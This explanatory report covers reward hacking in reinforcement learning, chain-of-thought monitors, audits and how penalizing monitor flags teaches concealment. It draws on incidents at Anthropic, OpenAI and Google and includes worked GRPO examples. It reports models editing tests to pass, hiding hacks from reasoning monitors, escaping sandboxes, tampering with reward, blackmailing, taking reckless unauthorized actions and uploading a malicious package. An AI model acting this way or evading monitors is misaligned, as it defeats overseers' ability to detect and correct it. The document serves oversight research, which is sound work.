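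METR had much more access for its November reviews, which covered a different risk, that of AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

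Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that access is not the only problem. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so outside auditors have no agreed standard to apply. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks because it is safer or because it learned to do well on them during training.

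### From a finding to a change in training

After an audit, people can repair an environment, change the data or restart the run from an earlier checkpoint. These fixes take effect much more slowly than a penalty in the reward, which affects the next update, about 40 minutes later in the ByteDance run.

Some of the delay comes from sampling. Suppose a developer reads 10 of the 1,024 rollouts in each step and catches 80 percent of the hacks among them. If a hack stays at 0.09 percent of rollouts, its rate in the programming exercises before training, the first correct flag takes about 139 steps on average. The hack in those exercises spread to most answers within 200 steps. The audit would flag it sooner as it became more common, but by then the policy would already have started to learn it.

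Anthropic had to undo learning of this kind in February 2026. During reinforcement learning, Mythos Preview had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

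A small audit can lead to a lot of wasted compute if it finds a problem late. Losing three days would have added 27 percent to the compute of an 11-day run like ByteDance's, slightly more than the 25 percent it would take for a model as large as the policy to read every rollout. Three days would be a smaller share of a longer run, and reading everything wouldn't guarantee an earlier discovery.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and put them back only after repairs.

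Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments that monitoring or review had shown to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This is good evidence that hackable environments can cause wider misbehaviour. However, the experiment used only hackable environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in a normal training mixture.

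The response can take longer still when the cause is less obvious than a loophole. Anthropic tries to keep its audits useful by separating three sets of data. It never trains on or tunes against the monitor or audit that found the problem. Researchers build a simple test that recreates the behaviour, try out fixes on it, and take the training data for the fix from a third source that differs from both. This took several months for the tendency of Claude models to resort to blackmail in some tests. The company has left some other problems alone, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it hasn't yet studied their causes well enough.

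Anthropic responded faster to the reckless actions in early versions of Mythos Preview, adding environments that penalize behaviour such as gaining unauthorized access or deleting things to get around an obstacle. It designed these environments to differ from its evaluations and didn't adjust them to improve evaluation scores. The final model behaved much better but was still sometimes reckless.

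After the break-ins during cybersecurity tests came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. OpenAI also reported slowing its reinforcement learning for safety reasons, according to Cotra. At the end of August, most of Anthropic's training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

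## Which affordable signals are kept out of training on purpose?

A penalty in the reward changes the policy at the next update, while an audit finding can take weeks or months to lead to a fix. Developers still keep some accurate monitors out of the reward, even when they have enough compute to use them there. The clearest example is a monitor that reads the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

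Grading the chain of thought takes little compute. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter policy writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token answer. A 7-billion-parameter judge adds 0.25 percent to an 8*N* step if it reads only the answer, and 2.5 percent if it also reads the reasoning, according to the overhead formula. A developer who already monitors the reasoning during training has the verdicts and can turn them into a penalty with one subtraction per rollout.

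By March 2025, OpenAI was using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of its most advanced model while that model trained. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe using GPT-4o's flags to find and repair faulty environments. They recommend that developers not put strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which is also the title of his post about it.

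Anthropic's rule against training on monitors' outputs goes further, covering monitors that read activations as well as those that read reasoning, though the company admits two exceptions for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why a penalty can teach concealment

Suppose a policy generates four rollouts for one programming prompt. Two are honest attempts that fail the tests and get a reward of 0, and two are hacks that pass and get a reward of 1. The policy's reasoning discusses the hack in only one of the two, so a chain-of-thought monitor flags only that one. The table shows the GRPO advantages under four ways of handling the flag.

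| Treatment of the flagged rollout | Honest failures | Discussed hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Subtract 1 from its reward | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Drop it before computing advantages | −0.71 | no update | +1.41 |
| Drop it after computing advantages | −1.00 | no update | +1.00 |

The penalty discourages the discussed hack, but it also strengthens the update towards the silent one, now the only rewarded rollout in the group. This is harmful only if the policy sometimes writes silent hacks, and it has many chances to do so in a long run.

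A developer who trains against a monitor also loses information. Suppose a policy hacks in 20 percent of its answers and a monitor catches 95 percent of the hacks. If the developer blocks every flagged answer, undetected hacks make up 1 percent of all answers. Now suppose that training against the monitor halves the hacking rate but reduces the monitor's recall to zero. Undetected hacks then rise to 10 percent of answers. The flags disappear, just as they would if training had eliminated the hacking, so the developer can't use the monitor to tell which happened.

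### OpenAI's experiment

Baker and colleagues had an unusually good monitor in GPT-4o. During the training run they watched, the model found two ways to pass programming tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every environment. GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model, but it caught 95 percent of these hacks when it read the model's reasoning along with its actions. It caught only 60 percent when it read the actions alone.

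To test the effect of a penalty, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model to repair small programs until all the tests passed. They told the model not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. In one run, they rewarded any solution that passed, while in the other they also required that GPT-4o, which saw only the reasoning, raise no flag.

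Cheating rose steadily without the penalty, and by the middle of training the monitor caught almost all of it. With the penalty, the model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

The set-up made concealment easier than it might be elsewhere. The monitor couldn't see the model's actions, where an edited test would have been obvious, and the hack was so simple that the model hardly needed to reason about it. Baker and colleagues accept that more complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without writing the plan down, but they expect this difficulty to shrink as models get better at working without written reasoning.

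The penalty clearly helped early in training, when the model solved more problems than the unpenalized one and cheated no more. In principle, a developer could stop there. But Baker and colleagues could see when the benefit ended because they had an independent check for cheating, which a developer with thousands of varied environments usually wouldn't have.

### Accidents at Google and Anthropic

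Google repeated the experiment by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements:

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | down 61% |
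| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If hacks became 26 percent more common, as the signs in the solutions suggest, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks with some mention fell by only about 10 percent. The 61 percent fall therefore greatly overstates any improvement. Much of it probably came from the model writing less about hacks it still carried out or hacks it considered and rejected.

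Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run done after Google had hidden the reasoning from the scorer. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how fast a production model would change. Some models may also be more capable of concealment. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

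In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had affected the training of production models. The error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

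Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader matters only if the reasoning can affect the score. A program that compares a final number with the right answer doesn't use the reasoning. But in some cases preference models also received the reasoning, and they could have given lower scores when it stated an intention to cheat.

Anthropic's August risk report, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives revised figures for the share of exposed episodes: 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6. More than once, the company believed it had removed almost every leak and then found others. By thezvi's account, Anthropic thinks the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task while a monitor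 watches.

Other observations of Mythos Preview fit this explanation but don't prove it. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, when the model's transcript already contained an attempt to compromise research, the model sometimes continued it. When it did, its outputs departed from its stated reasoning much more often than those of earlier models. But Mythos Preview is also far more capable than those models, which alone could explain the difference.

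Testing for these leaks takes little compute, so compute wasn't the reason they lasted. A developer can change only the reasoning in a finished rollout and check whether the reward changes. If 8 percent of episodes leak, a random sample of 36 has a 95 percent chance of including one that does. If 0.2 percent leak, the same chance requires a sample of about 1,500. Leaks cluster by environment, so checking a few rollouts from each environment before training would work better than random sampling. When Anthropic rebuilt its training environments in the spring, it made them conform to an agreed specification and added technical safeguards against this kind of leak.

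### OpenAI's accident and the dispute over harm

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also seen the reasoning of the models they were scoring. It had built software to detect such exposure and then scanned its earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm, and gave three kinds of evidence:

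- The graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning.
- A score for monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, deliberate grading of the reasoning didn't noticeably change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than any released model's training had.

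Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, saw an early draft, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agreed with the conclusion. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

These tests could still miss effects that are too small or too specific. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 rollouts per million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake), so the grader's average score would hardly change. The monitorability score wouldn't change either if the model learned never to mention such goals but otherwise reasoned as before. The reviewer estimates a roughly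 3 percent chance that the exposure suppressed this kind of evidence.

Such a model might still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning while acting on it, so a monitor of its actions could keep working. But researchers would learn less about the model's goals beforehand. OpenAI may be able to rule out this scenario using its own records. With a detector of 80 percent recall, about 3,700 affected rollouts from early in training would give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct flag.

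Even small effects are hard to dismiss at this scale. The reviewer guesses that the reinforcement learning might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, the affected grader scored 150 billion of them. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's score only 1 percent of the time, 1.5 billion tokens would still have been under training pressure, plausibly more than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true token count but treats it as commercially sensitive.

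Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on whether developers grade the chain of thought directly. A laboratory that never does so could still end up with a less informative chain of thought. Developers fine-tune new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. Rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

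### What it costs to hold a signal back

Baker and colleagues use the term *monitorability tax* for what developers give up when they leave a model's reasoning unpenalized. Part of it is lost performance, since the penalized model in their experiment solved more problems honestly than the unpenalized one. Another part is the delay in fixing behaviour by other means, which at Anthropic has ranged from three days for a rollback to several months for research.

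A developer can instead use the monitor after training, by discarding flagged answers and having the model try again. This doesn't change the weights, but it multiplies the compute for each answer. If one attempt in four passes, the model has to write four answers on average. Baker and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts, and by the middle of training the unpenalized model often produced none that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized model did better even when both could retry. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly for the penalized model, while it stayed low for the unpenalized one.

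Shortening the reasoning may be the larger temptation, because halving the length of every rollout saves about half the compute in a training step, far more than the 2.5 percent that the small judge adds. But a length penalty also puts pressure on the chain of thought. Baker and colleagues had seen no problem from this, but warned that a model might learn to do more of its reasoning in its activations, which a text monitor can't read. The penalty would then make the chain of thought less useful for oversight, even if no one graded its content.

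One could object that the chain of thought is too unreliable to be worth protecting. In one of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Anthropic found that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it wasn't, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that Mythos Preview wrote nothing about the suspicions of being tested that Anthropic found in its activations.

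Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete account of its thinking. It makes the weaker claim that a model can't get much benefit from long step-by-step reasoning without writing the steps in readable form. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. If the claim holds, a covert plan would have to appear in the text unless it was simple enough for the model to work out without writing it down. That is a good reason to protect the chain of thought as one oversight signal among several, but not to rely on it alone.

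### Ways to use a monitor with less pressure

Filtering out flagged rollouts raises the advantage of silent hacks less than penalizing those rollouts does, and doesn't raise it at all if the software computes advantages before filtering. But filtering still favours concealment, because the policy learns from silent hacks and not from discussed ones. It also does less than a penalty to stop hacking, as shown in the early benchmark of probes and judges on the programming loophole.

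Anthropic uses its training monitors to filter data for supervised fine-tuning. In its second exception to the rule, it fine-tuned Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from older models, after removing some with filters that could read the models' reasoning. If such a filter caught every hack that a model discussed, the only hacks left to imitate would be ones the models didn't discuss. The pressure toward undiscussed hacks is limited because the older models' transcripts are fixed and nobody is training those models to get past the filter.

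A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it to choose between finished runs. Choosing one run out of eight uses at most three bits of information from the monitor, while a yes-or-no verdict on each of a million rollouts can supply up to a million bits. The chosen run might still be the one that best hides misbehavior from the monitor, but none of the runs was trained against the monitor. Running eight versions of the last 5 percent of training adds 35 percent to the total compute, which is more than a model as large as the policy would need to read every rollout.

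Repairing an environment after a flag also puts some pressure on the policy not to discuss the loopholes it exploits. If engineers fix only the loopholes it discusses, exploiting the others still earns reward. Baker and colleagues consider this effect very small and had found no evidence of it, but they list it as a question for research.

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the misbehaviour. Anthropic did this in the environments it added to curb reckless actions by Mythos Preview. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, so misbehaving covertly earns no more reward than failing honestly. In some of them, the transcript begins after the misbehaviour, and the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

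With that design, a bug can cause the model to be trained on the misbehaviour as well as the admission. This happened with a similar fine-tuning dataset while Anthropic was preparing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An early version became about twice as likely as Mythos Preview, at a comparable stage, to go along with harmful text already written in its name. Anthropic fixed the dataset and restarted training from a point before the mistake.

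The same incentives help explain why training on probes had mixed results in 2026. Wong and colleagues penalized hacking that earned reward, and some policies evaded their probes. Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections and ran their probes on a frozen model, and the probes kept working. Penalizing behaviour that earns reward is therefore likely to cause more concealment than rewarding something the model can readily learn to do.

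### Anthropic's classifier for high-risk environments

Anthropic faced this problem under time pressure in the summer of 2026. After the break-ins, it built a classifier for its cybersecurity evaluations to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Using the same classifier in reinforcement learning could create an unintended penalty. A task that ends early usually gets no reward, so an escape attempt that the classifier caught would score worse than one it missed. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier, but doesn't say how. One plausible method is to leave interrupted episodes out of the update, which would correspond to the last row of the table of advantages.

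Running a classifier on each action probably takes little compute compared with running the policy, so the training time lost during the several-week pause likely mattered more. At the end of August, a further version of the classifier was still pending for some environments.

### How low cost increases the pressure

A signal that takes little compute can score every rollout, which exposes it to far more optimization. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each uses such a signal about a million times, and each score changes the weights. Running an automated behavioural audit every 100 steps would produce 23,000 sessions, and the results would affect the policy only through a few human decisions.

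Repetition also mattered when Anthropic tested its training monitor. Mythos Preview got hacks below the threshold for a severe issue only when it could revise them many times.

Querying a monitor less often doesn't alone remove the incentive to hide hacks from it. Suppose a perfect monitor checks 1 percent of rollouts and subtracts 3 from the reward for each hack it finds. The average penalty for a hack is then only 0.03, too little to deter hacking. Subtracting 300 would restore the deterrent, but, leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, it would also restore the full incentive to hide. An audit avoids this problem because it subtracts nothing from the reward.

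Amortization can indirectly expose a held-out signal to training pressure. Suppose a laboratory reserves an expensive judge for audits, but also trains a probe to imitate the judge's verdicts and uses that probe as a penalty on every rollout. The probe will copy some of the judge's mistakes, and a policy that learns to exploit those will get past both. If the audit finds few hacks, the laboratory can't tell whether the penalty worked or the policy learned to fool the judge. It needs a second judge that didn't label the probe's training data and tends to make different mistakes. At the price used earlier for sampled audits, having that judge read 37,000 episodes would cost about $190.
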